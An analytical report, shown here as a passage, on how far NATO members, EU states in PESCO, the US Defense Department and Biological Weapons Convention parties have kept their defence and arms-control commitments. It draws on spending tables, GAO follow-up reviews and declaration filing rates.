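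NATO also reports that annual spending by the European members and Canada rose by 106% in real terms between 2014 and 2025. Four countries, including Finland and Sweden, joined during that period, and NATO's totals include them only from the year they joined. Part of the increase may therefore be money that these countries were already spending before they joined.

The 2% guideline succeeded as a spending commitment, and spending is easier to measure than capability, but meeting the guideline doesn't show what the money bought. Greece has long spent more than 2% of its GDP on defense, but Deni points out that about 70% of its defense budget went on personnel and that it typically sent fewer troops to NATO's mission in Afghanistan than Latvia did.

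Deni's more favourable evidence is that in 2017 the allies accepted every capability target NATO's planners had proposed, for the first time since the end of the Cold War. In earlier rounds, some targets had not been accepted by any ally. The turning point came in February, when Portuguese officials arrived at their country's examination with instructions to reject some targets and with several allies ready to object on Portugal's behalf. During a break, NATO officials appealed to them to drop the plan for the sake of solidarity. The Portuguese agreed, and no other ally sought support for rejecting its targets during the rest of the round.

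Accepting a target doesn't guarantee that a member will meet it, but NATO staff found members making serious efforts to acquire expensive capabilities that they had accepted reluctantly, including a few that they had at first contested. This suggests that members sometimes promise more than they already planned to do.

Other members hedged, some by postponing their delivery dates and one by saying that it could begin to provide a heavy brigade with 24 months' notice. Deni describes this offer as a rolling, indefinite delay. NATO's planners had also made the promises easier to accept by lengthening the "short term" from five years to six and the "medium term" from 15 years to 19. Deni counts this among the reasons for the success. The extra time may have been sensible, since the planners had also raised the requirements, but some shortfalls will have looked less urgent simply because the deadline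 moved.

### What moved the budgets?

Deni considered eight possible explanations for the 2017 agreement and settled on three: the threat from Russia, pressure from Washington and the work of NATO's staff. He found little sign that public opinion, the economy or the type of government made much difference. In 2016, for instance, most European publics wanted defence spending to stay where it was. His evidence comes mainly from 25 people closely involved in the process, nearly all of whom mentioned the changed threat. Some of them worked for NATO, though, and had an obvious reason to think well of its staff.

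Interviews about one planning round can't measure how much each cause contributed. It would also be hard to estimate this with a regression, because the allies all made the 2% pledge on the same day in 2014, the year Russia first attacked Ukraine. Every member experienced both, so a simple comparison of budgets before and after 2014 would count the invasion's effect as part of the pledge's.

Later events make it a little easier to separate the effect of the pledge from that of the threat from Russia. The pledge was the same in 2023 as in 2015, but only five more members reached 2% in its first seven years, and 14 did in the next three. The obvious change between the two periods was Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Geography also suggests that the threat mattered, since four of the first five were Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia. However, the pledge's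 deadline was 2024, and deadlines also tend to produce a late rush.

American pressure fits the timing less well, at least before 2025. President Obama complained in 2016 that most allies were still below 2%. Donald Trump, as a candidate that year, suggested that the United States should reconsider defending allies that did not pay, and he kept pressing them to pay throughout his first term. Only eight members had reached the guideline by the end of 2021. But that count leaves out countries that moved from 1.2% to 1.6%, and European spending rose every year. Washington also had a more specific influence on the 2017 round. Allies had usually avoided targets by leaving them to the United States, but this time the American delegation said that its country would not take on any target that another ally refused.

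A threat to leave an ally undefended is harsher than the criticism that usually follows a missed target. It is not a formal penalty, because no NATO authority imposes it and no rule defines when it applies, but a government that believes the threat may react as it would to a very large penalty. The European allies' record on the 2% spending target therefore does not clearly show what promises achieve without threats.

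The pledge probably mattered most by giving everyone the same number to argue about. Simmons found that reputation works best when the standard is clear, and 2% of GDP is much clearer than a classified list of brigades. Deni adds that a target agreed by heads of government strengthens defence ministers in arguments with finance ministers. On this reading, Russia was the main reason members spent more, and the pledge made it easier for Washington and defence ministers to press them to do so. Nobody can say how many of the 22 countries would have reached 2% by 2024 without the pledge, but slow progress in the first seven years suggests that few would have done so because of the pledge alone.

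### Higher targets, and Britain's missing path

In June 2025 the allies raised both promises. Defence ministers adopted new capability targets, which include five times as much air and missile defence, thousands more tanks and armoured vehicles, and twice as much logistics, transport and medical support. According to UK Defence Journal's *NATO targets much faster defence production*, NATO's deputy secretary general said the targets were on average 30% higher than the old ones. As a rough illustration, a member that had met all its old targets would now have about 77% of what NATO asks for, so it would have a shortfall even though its forces were no weaker.

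Later that month, at a summit in The Hague, the leaders promised to raise spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. This includes 3.5% of GDP for core defence, which covers the capability targets, and up to 1.5% for related spending such as protecting infrastructure and preparing civilians for emergencies. *NATO summit in The Hague* (2025), published by the Warsaw research institute OSW, describes the goal as a response to the US president's demands. Three allies had already reached 3.5% in 2025.

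The new pledge includes more checks than the old one. Members agreed to submit annual plans showing a "credible, incremental path" to the goal, and they will review the balance and pace of spending in 2029. That review could reveal which countries have fallen behind or become an occasion to lower the target.

Early reactions were mostly positive. In June 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said that many countries were following through but some still had to do more (Dawn, *Hegseth hails defence progress by Nato allies, says some must 'do more'*, 2026). NATO's deputy head called the Ankara summit in July "transformational and successful". Both statements are weak evidence of delivery, because most major equipment ordered after June 2025 will take years to arrive.

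Britain is the clearest case of a member whose plans fall short of its promise. According to Chatham House's *Will NATO be convinced by the UK Defence Investment Plan?* (2026), the long-delayed plan, published in the summer of 2026, shows no visible path to the 3.5% of GDP Britain promised for 2035, or to the government's own goal of 3% in the next Parliament. Spending stays at 2.7% from 2027–28 to 2029–30, and the plan appears to be £1.2 billion a year short even at that level. Nuclear forces will take 25% of the defence budget, up from 20%, which leaves a smaller share for the conventional forces that make up most of NATO's new priorities.

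Germany, which made the same pledge as Britain, plans to spend 3.7% of GDP on defence by 2030. Russia threatens both countries, so the threat alone cannot explain the difference between them. Chatham House points to Britain's economic and fiscal problems, which make it harder to increase spending.

The plan does put more money into air and missile defence, drones and readiness, so Britain may close some capability gaps while it falls behind on spending. But it also notes that all allies will review their spending in 2029, and Chatham House thinks others could read this as a hint that Britain hopes to avoid meeting the targets in full. If the allies did relax the targets then, part of Britain's shortfall would disappear only because the targets had changed.

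As NATO's secretary general in 2000, George Robertson wrote to the members about their progress on the 1999 list. He later led the defence review that the British plan was meant to carry out. In 2026, he told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the plan failed to project the 3.5% commitment forward, and that some defence companies would have gone bust while waiting for the plan. A promise without a budget can make a gap harder to close if the firms that would have supplied the equipment have closed.

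The senior official who spoke to the UK Defence Journal said NATO was "not so much interested in money" as in whether members were on a clear path to delivering what it needed. The official expected talks in autumn 2026 to set the terms of the next planning cycle, using revised force requirements. Members will therefore start negotiating their next targets long before they can deliver those they accepted in 2025.

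## Have EU states kept their joint defence commitments?

Most EU countries also belong to NATO and must use the same forces to keep their promises to both. The EU puts more weight than NATO does on members planning, researching and buying weapons together. EU members have kept their promises to spend more on defence, but have mostly failed to spend the money jointly.

### Sixty thousand troops by 2003

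At a summit in Helsinki in December 1999, EU leaders promised that by 2003 they would be able to send up to 60,000 troops on a mission within 60 days and keep them there for at least a year. Within a year, governments had pledged about 100,000 soldiers, but they were short of equipment for operating far from home, such as transport and refuelling aircraft. In 2001 they adopted the European Capability Action Plan, under which groups of volunteer countries looked for ways to fill these gaps.

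In May 2003 EU ministers declared that the Union could carry out the full range of missions it had planned for, but added that known shortfalls still limited what it could do, especially in large or dangerous operations. A year later leaders set a new goal for 2010, built around battlegroups of about 1,500 troops. The Helsinki goal formally remained, but governments now concentrated on the new one, which was much easier to meet. One good reason for the change was that an EU mission to Congo in 2003 had shown that a small, quick force could be useful.

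### Promises described as "more binding"

The next big attempt was Permanent Structured Cooperation, or PESCO, which began in December 2017 under a treaty clause unused since 2009. Hofer and Leuprecht (2026), in *PESCO at the Crossroads*, attribute the clause's revival to Russia's seizure of Crimea, Britain's decision to leave the EU and Donald Trump's doubts about NATO. France wanted a small group of militarily serious countries with strict targets, while Germany wanted nearly everyone to join for the sake of unity. The result was closer to the German idea. Of the 28 EU members at the time, 25 joined at the start. Denmark joined in 2023, and Malta is now the only EU country outside.

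Each participant accepted 20 "more binding commitments" on spending, planning, operations, capability gaps and the defence industry. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 13 November 2023 assessing the progress made* (2023) describes the yearly check on them. Every member submits a national plan for meeting the commitments, the EU's foreign-policy chief writes a report based on the plans, and the Council, where the governments themselves sit, responds with recommendations. According to EUbusiness, a news site, the founders contrasted these regular assessments with the EU's earlier "voluntary approach". But joining was still voluntary, and members choose which projects to take part in.

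PESCO's rules also include a penalty. Under Article 46(4) of the EU treaty, the Council of the European Union can suspend a member that no longer meets the commitments, by a qualified majority in which that member has no vote. The Council appears never to have done so. All 25 founders and Denmark were still participating in February 2026. The Council responded to the shortfalls it found in 2023 by encouraging, inviting and calling on members to do better.

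Germany's preference for a large membership may help explain this, because expelling a country would defeat the purpose of including it. Another obstacle is that several benchmarks apply to the members' combined spending, so the group can miss a target without any one government clearly breaking its commitment.

Public pressure is weak too. The yearly report assesses how far each member has fulfilled its commitments, but the EU published only the first 11 of the 2024 edition's 32 pages and deleted some passages from those. The published pages do not name any country that has fallen short. Voters in an EU country would struggle to find out whether their own government is behind, whereas investors could see when a government broke the IMF's rule on payments.

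### More money, spent separately

The European Defence Agency (EDA), which supports joint military projects, collects spending figures from defence ministries. The table uses the latest figures, from the EDA's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026), which cover all 27 EU members, including Malta.

| What members promised | Benchmark | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defence budgets regularly | Growth after inflation | Up 20% in a year, to €418 billion |
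| Invest in equipment and research | 20% of defence spending | 32% |
| Fund research and technology | 2% of defence spending | 1.6% |
| Buy equipment with other European countries | 35% of equipment spending | 11% |
| Do research with other European countries | 20% of research and technology spending | Below 20%; only nine members reported |

When PESCO began, only two of its members spent 2% of GDP on defence, whereas 23 EU members did in 2025. As with NATO's spending guideline, the Russian threat probably explains most of this increase. The investment benchmark is slightly better evidence that PESCO made a difference. According to the Council of the European Union, investment was above the 20% benchmark every year from 2019 to 2025, starting three years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But NATO members had adopted a similar guideline for major equipment in 2014, and most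 EU countries were already trying to meet it.

Members did less well on research. The *Annual Report on the Status of PESCO Implementation* (2023), by the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, found that research and technology had fallen from 1.7% of defence spending to 1.1%, even though many members called innovation a priority. They were using their growing budgets to buy weapons already on the market. If research spending had stayed the same, a 12% rise in budgets, as in 2023, would have lowered its share only to about 1.5%, so members had probably cut research as well.

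The share has since recovered to 1.6%, leaving members about €1.9 billion a year short of the benchmark. Some of the change may be due to missing data, since several of the biggest spenders did not supply research figures for 2025.

The largest shortfall is in joint purchases. Among the 19 members that reported a figure, 11% of equipment spending went on purchases made with other European countries. The European Defence Agency also gives a figure of 24%, which includes purchases with partners outside the EU. Members spent €115 billion on equipment in 2025. If the 11% share roughly holds for all of them, about €13 billion of that went on joint European purchases, while the benchmark called for about €40 billion.

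This is roughly what Downs and colleagues would expect. Governments frightened by Russia wanted bigger budgets and more weapons anyway, so they had to change little to keep those promises. Buying jointly is harder, because a government has to accept a shared design and timetable and may have to give up orders for its own firms. The European External Action Service's *Annual Report on the Status of PESCO Implementation* (2024) found that most members did not treat European cooperation as their first choice for filling a capability gap.

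Chayes and Chayes might defend what governments did in 2022 and 2023 by arguing that a country short of ammunition cannot wait for two years of negotiations with its neighbours. That defence is fair for those years but less convincing for the whole period, because EU defence ministers agreed on the 35% and 2% benchmarks in 2007.

Members did better on their commitments about operations. According to the European External Action Service, by 2024 they had largely fulfilled their commitments to make their forces work together, move forces across borders and take decisions quickly. They had also reduced the gaps in the battlegroup roster, the list of countries providing troops on standby. Some EU missions still had critical gaps in personnel and equipment.

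### A deadline and a shorter list

In 2020, after PESCO's first strategic review, the Council set a target for members to fulfil all 20 commitments by the end of 2025. Members missed it, as the figures for research and joint purchases show. PESCO's website says that by 2025 the "overwhelming majority" of members had met the commitments on budgets and investment, but that European cooperation needed more effort. An article on the site about PESCO's *Progress report 2025* (2025) attributed many of the "persistent shortfalls" to uneven commitments by member states.

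By then the governments had already decided to change the list. The Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the PESCO Strategic Review* (2024) called for fewer, more concrete and measurable commitments for a new phase starting in 2026. The Council said this should not lower ambition. Clearer commitments would be easier to check, and Chayes and Chayes identify vague wording as one cause of failure. But shortening the list also makes it easier to drop commitments that members have missed. The Council specifically asked for more effort towards the research benchmark, but on joint purchases it called only for "more collaborative" investment and procurement, without mentioning the 35% benchmark.

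The European External Action Service suggested raising the minimum number of countries in a new PESCO project from two to three, but the Council weakened this to a preference. Germany then launched six projects in 2025, and five of them had only two participants, according to Cordet (2026), in *X-Ray (or Post-Mortem?) of Permanent Structured Cooperation and Insights for European Cooperation*.

### Do the same gaps keep coming back?

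Through the Coordinated Annual Review on Defence, the EU tries to get governments to look at each other's plans before they buy equipment. The European Defence Agency (EDA) discusses each country's plans with its defence ministry, compares them and suggests projects that several countries could share. Although the review is called annual, a full cycle takes two years. Governments take part voluntarily and can ignore the suggestions.

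Some of the projects the review recommends do make progress. The 2020 review identified a patrol ship as an opportunity for cooperation, and by 2024 the ship had EU funding for a certified design and a prototype. The PESCO Secretariat's *PESCO Projects Progress Report* (2024) presents this as a model of how the system should work, although the countries had started the project in 2019, before the review.

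Other gaps have been harder to close. One PESCO project on missile defence began in 2019 and a second in 2023. Defence ministers signed a letter of intent on air and missile defence in November 2024. According to PESCO, both projects were still developing concepts in 2025. Drones and missiles have become a bigger threat since 2019, so countries may need more protection than they did then.

The airlift shortfall is older still, as Europe already lacked large transport aircraft in 2001. NATO members ordered Airbus transports to fill the gap, and these have since entered service, but they cannot carry the largest loads. In 2024 the PESCO Secretariat reported that a project on outsized cargo had raised the problems of a possible gap in air transport and dependence on a single type of aircraft.

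These examples suggest that some gaps persist from one review to the next, but they do not show how many. The EU does not publish a full list of shortfalls that outsiders could compare across cycles. The broader complaint that governments plan and buy separately recurs more clearly, appearing in both the 2023 and 2024 PESCO annual reports. The European Defence Agency repeated it in 2026, saying that national approaches still dominated and made it harder for European forces to work together.

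### Is eight years too short?

PESCO's projects are meant to turn the commitments into equipment, training centres and shared organisations. Cordet, then at the French research institute IRIS, checked all 83 projects launched by the end of 2025 and found that only three had achieved their aims. Another 45 had produced an intermediate result, such as an agreed statement of what a new aircraft should be able to do, and 35 had produced nothing of practical use.

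Nine of the 83 projects had closed, six of them without producing results. Cordet gives governments some credit for admitting that those six were not working. But the number of closed projects would be a poor measure of success, because one of the three projects that achieved their aims was still open.

Official assessments of the projects are more favourable. In a July 2024 report, the PESCO Secretariat listed a project on planning EU crisis forces as having met its objectives, whereas Cordet counts the project's results as only intermediate. The secretariat also said that a project to build a platform for sharing information about cyberattacks was about to close because it had successfully developed a prototype. That project was still running at the end of 2025, and in September 2026 the EDA described it as moving towards procurement. The project may have promised only a prototype, but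 armed forces did not yet have a finished system to use.

A project can also succeed without fixing the shortfall. Cordet counts Military Mobility, which helps countries move troops and equipment across EU borders, among the three successes. The project created a network of national contact points that handle transit requests. But the European Defence Agency's *More PESCO projects enter delivery phase, report shows* (2026) describes continuing work on obstacles that slow those movements.

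Defenders of PESCO usually argue that military projects take a long time. A new ship or drone can take more than ten years, and 22 of the 83 projects began in 2023 or 2025. The European Defence Agency reports that more projects are reaching procurement, including a system for clearing sea mines. A network of logistics hubs is operating, and a centre that coordinates cyber defence is becoming a permanent EU body. Cordet's total of three may therefore rise fairly soon.

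Age doesn't fully explain the lack of results, because 11 of the 34 projects launched in 2017 and 2018 had delivered nothing by the end of 2025. In 2020 the members expected 26 projects to deliver results or become fully operational by 2025, but by July 2024 the secretariat expected half of them to do so and most of the others to finish between 2026 and 2029.

In February 2026 the European Parliament's research service warned that most projects launched since 2017 were still in the design or execution phase, according to Atlas Institute's *Industrial Attrition*. Findings like this strengthen the case for enforcement, but suspending a country looks like a poor way to speed up a shared project, because it would remove a partner, and perhaps its money, from a group that already has trouble cooperating. Suspension might be more effective at making governments keep promises that depend mainly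 on their own budgets, such as funding research.

Even a complete count of PESCO's results would not show how much PESCO contributed to them. France coordinates a PESCO project on secure military radios that produced a common standard, but Cordet notes that the countries involved did the work through a separate European armaments organisation. The gap in secure radios may be closing, but it might well have closed without PESCO.

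### Paying members to cooperate

The EU also offers money to countries and firms that work together. The European Defence Fund, which began in 2021, pays for joint research and development. It offered just over €1 billion in its 2025 call for proposals. Groups of companies receive a 10% bonus if their work is linked to a PESCO project. By September 2026, 30 PESCO projects were linked to the fund.

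According to Cordet, about three-quarters of the projects with such a link had produced at least an interim result, compared with just over half of all projects. The money may have helped, but it may also have gone to projects that were already doing well. The comparison also favours older projects, because Cordet could not include links to the fund's most recent awards.

The bonus also gives governments a reason to announce projects they have little intention of pursuing. Cordet suspects that some PESCO projects were created artificially to win more money from the fund, and says that a few are empty. He also notes that five of Germany's six new projects in 2025 matched topics the fund was likely to support. That could be sensible planning, since projects need funding, but it shows how easily a bonus can lead governments to promise more without fixing more shortfalls.

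In 2025 the EU introduced a much larger incentive, Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which offers members €150 billion in low-interest loans for defence purchases, paid out until 2030. To use the loans, at least two countries must buy together, with some exceptions. The loans reduce C, the cost of the fix in the earlier decision rule. A country that prefers to buy alone loses only the cheap credit.

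Spread evenly over 2026 to 2030, the loans would not raise joint purchases to the 35% benchmark in 2026, even if every euro paid for an additional joint purchase. They come to €30 billion a year, slightly more than the 2025 shortfall of about €27 billion, but equipment spending is growing quickly. The European Defence Agency's projections imply about €142 billion in 2026, and 35% of that is roughly €50 billion. With the loans, joint purchases would reach only about €43 billion.

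Many of the purchases will be ones that governments would have made anyway. A government may borrow cheaply for tanks it had already decided to buy, then invite a neighbour to join the order. The European Defence Agency reports that members have started opening existing contracts to one another, which it treats as an early sign of changing attitudes. Sharing a contract is useful because it can lower prices and give two armies the same equipment. But it will also raise the joint-purchase figure, even when the governments had already planned to buy the equipment, so the figure will overstate how much their plans have changed.

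It is therefore too early to say that the money has achieved more than the promises did. The promises have a long, poor record on joint purchases. When the agency compiled its report, few members had made full use of the new loans and budget rules, and the agency could not yet separate the effects of these measures from the general rise in spending. It expects clearer figures when members have finalised their budgets in 2027.

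## Do defence ministries act on their own reviews?

Besides the promises governments make to each other in NATO and the EU, a defence ministry can review its own failings and promise to correct them. The US Defense Department did this in 2014, after several incidents involving its nuclear forces and their senior leaders. It closed about two-thirds of the resulting items within six and a half years, but most of those closures came early. For some items, closure was weak evidence that the problem had been fixed.

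### 175 recommendations, counted as 247

An internal review, an independent review and a memorandum from the commander responsible for nuclear operations together produced 175 recommendations on staffing, security, morale, spare parts and the supervision of the nuclear forces. GAO reported in its first follow-up that the Secretary of Defense told an internal analysis office in November 2014 to track the work. The office created a separate item for each part of the department that a recommendation applied to, so the 175 recommendations became 247 items.

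The office built a central tracking tool. According to GAO, each entry names the office responsible and the cause of the problem, and sets out steps with dates. Entries also include process measures, which track whether the work is happening, such as whether someone has reviewed the staffing documents. Outcome measures track whether the work had the intended effect, such as whether more people stay in the job after an attempt to improve morale. In January 2018, on GAO's recommendation, the office added guidance on recording the risks of each fix.

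Once the responsible branch considered its work on an item complete, a working group checked whether the work had dealt with the underlying problem, and two more senior groups had to agree before the item could be closed. All three groups belonged to the department. Congress added an outside check by requiring GAO to review progress in each fiscal year from 2017 to 2021.

If the department splits a recommendation between the Navy and the Air Force and only the Navy finishes its part, the tool shows one of two items closed, although the original recommendation is incomplete. The department did not split the 13 recommendations from a 2015 review of its nuclear communications network, and one of them remained open in 2021 because only the Navy had finished.

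### A fast start, then a slow finish

| Date of count | Items closed, out of 247 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 151 | 61% |
| March 2020 | 156 | 63% |
| May 2021 | 165 | 67% |

The first two figures follow from GAO's 2020 report, and the third comes from its 2021 report. The department closed about 38 items a year in the first four years. It closed only 14 in the next two and a half years, and at that pace the remaining 82 would take almost 15 years. The actual pace was probably a little faster, because another 11 items were awaiting final review in May 2021. Officials also said the senior groups had met less often during the pandemic.

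Officials quoted by GAO said that most of the open items either concerned the long-term maintenance and purchase of nuclear systems or would stay open until the department could measure the results. They expected some items to take decades. An open item had therefore not necessarily been neglected, and waiting for measurable results is a stricter standard than closing an item when the paperwork is done.

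### Were the closed items fixed?

GAO judged the tool reliable for showing which items were open and which were closed. It had doubts about the surveys of working climate in each unit, which the department used as an outcome measure for many recommendations. The survey data contained errors and gaps, and few people had responded. Officials at the institute that used to run the surveys said they were meant to help commanders deal with problems as they arose, not to drive policy. The offices responsible for the recommendations had never checked whether the surveys were a suitable outcome measure.

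The communications review is a plainer example. By May 2021 the department had closed eight of the review's 13 recommendations. Officials had proposed closing four more because the department now had processes for working on the problems, even though it had not solved all of them. If the council in charge agreed, the declared closure rate would rise to 92%.

GAO also interviewed guards at the nuclear bases. The Air Force had funded more than 860 extra security posts since 2014, and guards said that special pay for patrolling the missile fields had improved morale. But the Air Force still had 527 unfilled positions in fiscal year 2021, on top of 4,636 funded ones, and guards often worked long hours. Some guards were happy with their cold-weather equipment, while others said they had bought more with their own money. The units chose which ordinary guards spoke to GAO, so the interviews can't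 show how common these complaints were.

Some fixes may have created new problems. The 2014 reviews recommended that fewer people spend very long periods at one base, and the Air Force changed its assignment policy. Personnel then warned that limiting the length of postings could leave the bases dependent on people without nuclear experience.

Even a fix that an outsider has confirmed may not last. In 2018 GAO asked the department to define the roles of the group that supervised the nuclear forces. The department did so in June 2019, and GAO recorded the recommendation as implemented. In January 2021 the department replaced the group with a new one. The new group's roles were unclear, and it had not met by August. GAO made much the same recommendation. The department then replaced that group too and defined its successor's roles, and GAO accepted this as sufficient.

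### How does this compare with GAO's own recommendations?

GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report, Fiscal Year 2025* gives the share of past recommendations that agencies across the government have implemented. The Defense Department's figures come from two of GAO's yearly letters to the defense secretary, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) and *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). The department's 2023 figures come from MeriTalk, a trade news site on government technology.

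| Fiscal year | Time allowed | All agencies | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 years | 75% | 69% |
| 2024 | 4 years | 70% | about 58% |
| 2025 | 5 years | 77% | 67% |

The rise in 2025 is misleading because GAO switched that year from a four-year to a five-year measure. GAO's reason was that agencies now face more complex problems and need longer to respond. The 2024 and 2025 rows therefore both appear to describe recommendations made in fiscal year 2020. Agencies had implemented 70% of them after four years and 77% after five, which is progress on one batch but doesn't show that agencies have become quicker. Even with the extra year, GAO missed its target of 80%.

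The Defense Department was below the average each time, by 6 to 12 percentage points. The average includes the department's own recommendations, so its gap with the other agencies must be somewhat larger.

After four years the department had closed 61% of the items from its own nuclear reviews, a rate between its two four-year rates for GAO's recommendations. It seems to act on its own reviews about as often as on an outsider's. I would have expected the nuclear items to do better, since the secretary had ordered the work and Congress wanted an annual report on it. They may actually have done worse than GAO's recommendations, since the 61% counts items the department itself decided to close, while GAO decides when its recommendations count as implemented.

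### Why act on advice that GAO cannot enforce?

GAO cannot fine an agency, but it checks on most of its recommendations at least once a year and publishes their status in a database. In fiscal year 2025, according to GAO, it also sent 31 letters to department and agency heads about the recommendations it considered most important. For the first time, it also wrote to the chief financial and information officers of some agencies. Copies of the Defense Department's letters go to committees in Congress, which controls the department's budget.

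Congress can hold a hearing, write a recommendation into law or, as GAO reminds the department, withhold funds "when appropriate". Withholding funds would be a penalty, so the arrangement is not entirely without penalties. But Congress has no duty to use this power when an agency ignores GAO, and the threat is too vague to explain why an agency acts on one recommendation and not another. Committees also ask GAO to testify less often than they did, with 46 requests in fiscal year 2025 compared with 72 three years earlier.

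The way GAO words its recommendations probably has a large effect on how many are implemented. All four of its 2021 recommendations on the nuclear forces asked for guidance or a written account of who does what. The department agreed with all four and met them with memoranda and supporting documents. GAO treats its implementation rate as a measure of its own performance, which gives it a reason to ask for what agencies are able and willing to do. Such recommendations can still be useful, but a high implementation rate may partly reflect modest requests, much as Downs and colleagues argue that high compliance with treaties reflects easy promises.

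The department agreed with three recommendations made in 2021 about sailors' fatigue, but all three were still open in June 2025. A Navy survey found that the two main causes of poor sleep were workload and uncomfortable mattresses. By October 2024 the Navy had ordered every ship to replace its mattresses during maintenance, but it still had too few sailors. It also could not expand two promising trials of fatigue monitoring because they had no dedicated funding.

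### A yearly list of defects

In its letters to the secretary, GAO publicly reports how many of its most important recommendations, which it calls priority recommendations, the department has not finished. That number has fallen quickly, but the total number of open recommendations has not.

| Date of letter | Priority recommendations open | All recommendations open |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 90 | 1,447 |
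| June 2025 | 79 | 1,359 |
| July 2026 | 53 | 1,567 |

The total depends partly on how many new recommendations GAO makes, so its rise does not show that the department slowed down. The priority list shrank partly because GAO removed the priority status of some recommendations that the department had not implemented. Between the last two letters, 33 recommendations left the list and seven joined it. The department had implemented 17 of the 33, and the other 16 had only lost their priority status. Counting all 33 as fixes would almost double the true number.

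There can be good reasons to remove an item. In the previous year, GAO removed priority status from two recommendations because of new presidential orders. In one, GAO had asked the department to find the causes of any disparities in the military justice system. The orders changed the government's policy on diversity but did not establish whether the disparities existed or what caused them.

The department has implemented roughly a fifth of the priority list each year: 19 of 89 items in the year to June 2024, then 15 of 90 and 17 of 79. The secretary's personal attention may have helped, but the department was still slow to implement these items.

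The department's accounts have been a known problem for much longer. GAO put its financial management on a public list of high-risk government operations in 1995. GAO (2026) reports that auditors have issued thousands of findings and recommendations over the past 30 years, but that the department has never received a clean opinion, in which auditors confirm that its financial statements are reliable. The department has made some progress in recent years, and in 2025 the secretary committed to getting a clean opinion within four years.

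In the F-35 fighter programme, the department has resolved only part of such a problem. In 2022 GAO recommended that it write a strategy for correcting its poor records of F-35 equipment and develop procedures for checking the data, much of which contractors hold. By June 2025 the department had dealt with the strategy, but in July 2026 GAO was still asking for the procedures.

### An owner, a deadline, a checker and money

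All 247 nuclear items had a named owner, so ownership cannot explain why the department closed some and not others. Lacking an owner does seem to cause problems, however. The independent review in 2014 found nuclear work spread across the department with nobody clearly accountable, much as NATO's auditors blamed a complicated set of committees for delays to shared projects. Repeated changes to the supervising group made it harder to say who was in charge.

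The tracking tool also had dates, but those responsible could change them, so they worked more like forecasts than deadlines. When the department asked for updates on open items in April 2020, the Air Force and Navy revised their expected completion dates but not their measures of success. The department set a firmer schedule, at least on paper, in October 2022, when it told its branches to reassess the measures by February 2023 and every year after that.

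A checker cannot guarantee a fix either, since thirty years of audits have not produced reliable accounts. In the nuclear case, GAO mainly added information. Without its interviews and its examination of the survey data, an outsider would have seen a 67% closure rate and had little reason to question it.

Finished and unfinished work differ more clearly in their funding. The Air Force funded extra posts and pay for its guards, who noticed the difference in pay. The department abandoned a planned dashboard for monitoring long-term problems in the nuclear forces because adding the necessary data would have cost too much, and the Navy's fatigue trials stalled for lack of funds. Still, the department receives almost half the money Congress votes on each year and cannot reliably account for it, so a large budget helps only if someone sets part of it aside for the repair.

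## What follows when arms-control and nuclear-security reviews find gaps?

When GAO doubts that the US Defense Department has fixed a problem, it can ask for records and interview the people involved. Checkers often have less access in agreements between governments about dangerous weapons and materials, and one important agreement has no checker. Penalties are very rare in all five arrangements below, so they cannot explain much of the difference in results.

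| Arrangement | What governments promised | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons declarations | Yearly reports on laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine factories | Nobody |
| Nuclear action plan of 2010 | 64 steps on disarmament, the spread of weapons and nuclear energy | The members together, about every five years |
| Nuclear Security Summits | Steps that each government chose for itself | Two private groups |
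| Safety reviews of nuclear plants | Action on the reviewers' findings | Foreign experts, if the country invites them |
| Destruction of chemical weapons | Destruction of all declared stocks by a fixed date, as a legal duty | International inspectors on site |

### Forty years of biological declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no provision for inspections. To help make up for this, its members agreed in 1986 to send each other yearly declarations about activities that might otherwise arouse suspicion. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) lists the original subjects, which included high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 the members added biological defence research, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

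Each declaration covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April. A country with nothing to report is supposed to say so, which means a missing form is a shortfall even if the country has no relevant laboratories. But the convention does not require the forms, and later conferences have only urged members to send them.

| Year | Members that filed | Share of all members |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 | 16% |
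| 1995 | 51 | 39% |
| 2003 | 35 | 23% |
| 2007 | 66 | 42% |
| 2015 | 73 | 42% |
| 2021 | 94 | 51% |
| 2023 | 106 | 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | 60% |
| 2025 (to 12 September) | 108 | 57% |

The figures up to 2021 come from *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023). Daniel Feakes heads the BWC Implementation Support Unit, a tiny United Nations office that serves the treaty's members. The totals for 2023 and 2024 come from *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025), an independent report on the treaty's meetings. The latest total comes from the support unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The last three percentages use the number of members at the time.

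The number of declarations fell by a third between 1996 and 2003, and the share of members filing stayed close to 42% from 2007 to 2015. Most of the later rise came after 2019. Members introduced no penalty in those years, but the support unit began to offer much more help. In August 2025, Feakes told members that his unit had run 55 training events since 2022, with participants from 145 member countries, according to a United Nations transcript (2025). The number of members that had never filed a declaration had dropped from 62 in 2020 to 35, and the number filing on time had risen from 39 to 67.

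Officials had told the unit that they lacked staff or had no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. Help suits these problems better than threats do, as it did with the missing ozone reports.

But the unit was assessing its own work, and the COVID-19 pandemic probably made governments more interested in biological risks anyway. Poverty does not fully explain why some members do not file, since Iceland and Kuwait were among those that filed nothing from 2017 to 2021. The unit says it has heard little from such countries about their reasons.

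Filing a form fixes only the failure to report. Other members still have to judge whether the form is accurate, and few seem to try. The support unit has no mandate to analyse the forms, and Feakes noted that some countries sent only a general statement. In a 2024 workshop poll of about 60 national officials, 29% said they never looked at other countries' declarations, 30% hardly ever did, and only 7% read them regularly. Outside researchers can't review all the declarations either, because about 65% of the countries that had filed by August 2025 had restricted theirs to other governments. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues also count restricted access and the lack of analysis among the system's main weaknesses.

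Russia is one of only nine countries that have filed the forms every year since 1987, but for the first few of those years Moscow was running a very large secret biological weapons programme. Its filing record alone would have placed the Soviet Union among the most compliant countries. Western governments learned of the programme's scale mainly from defectors, before President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

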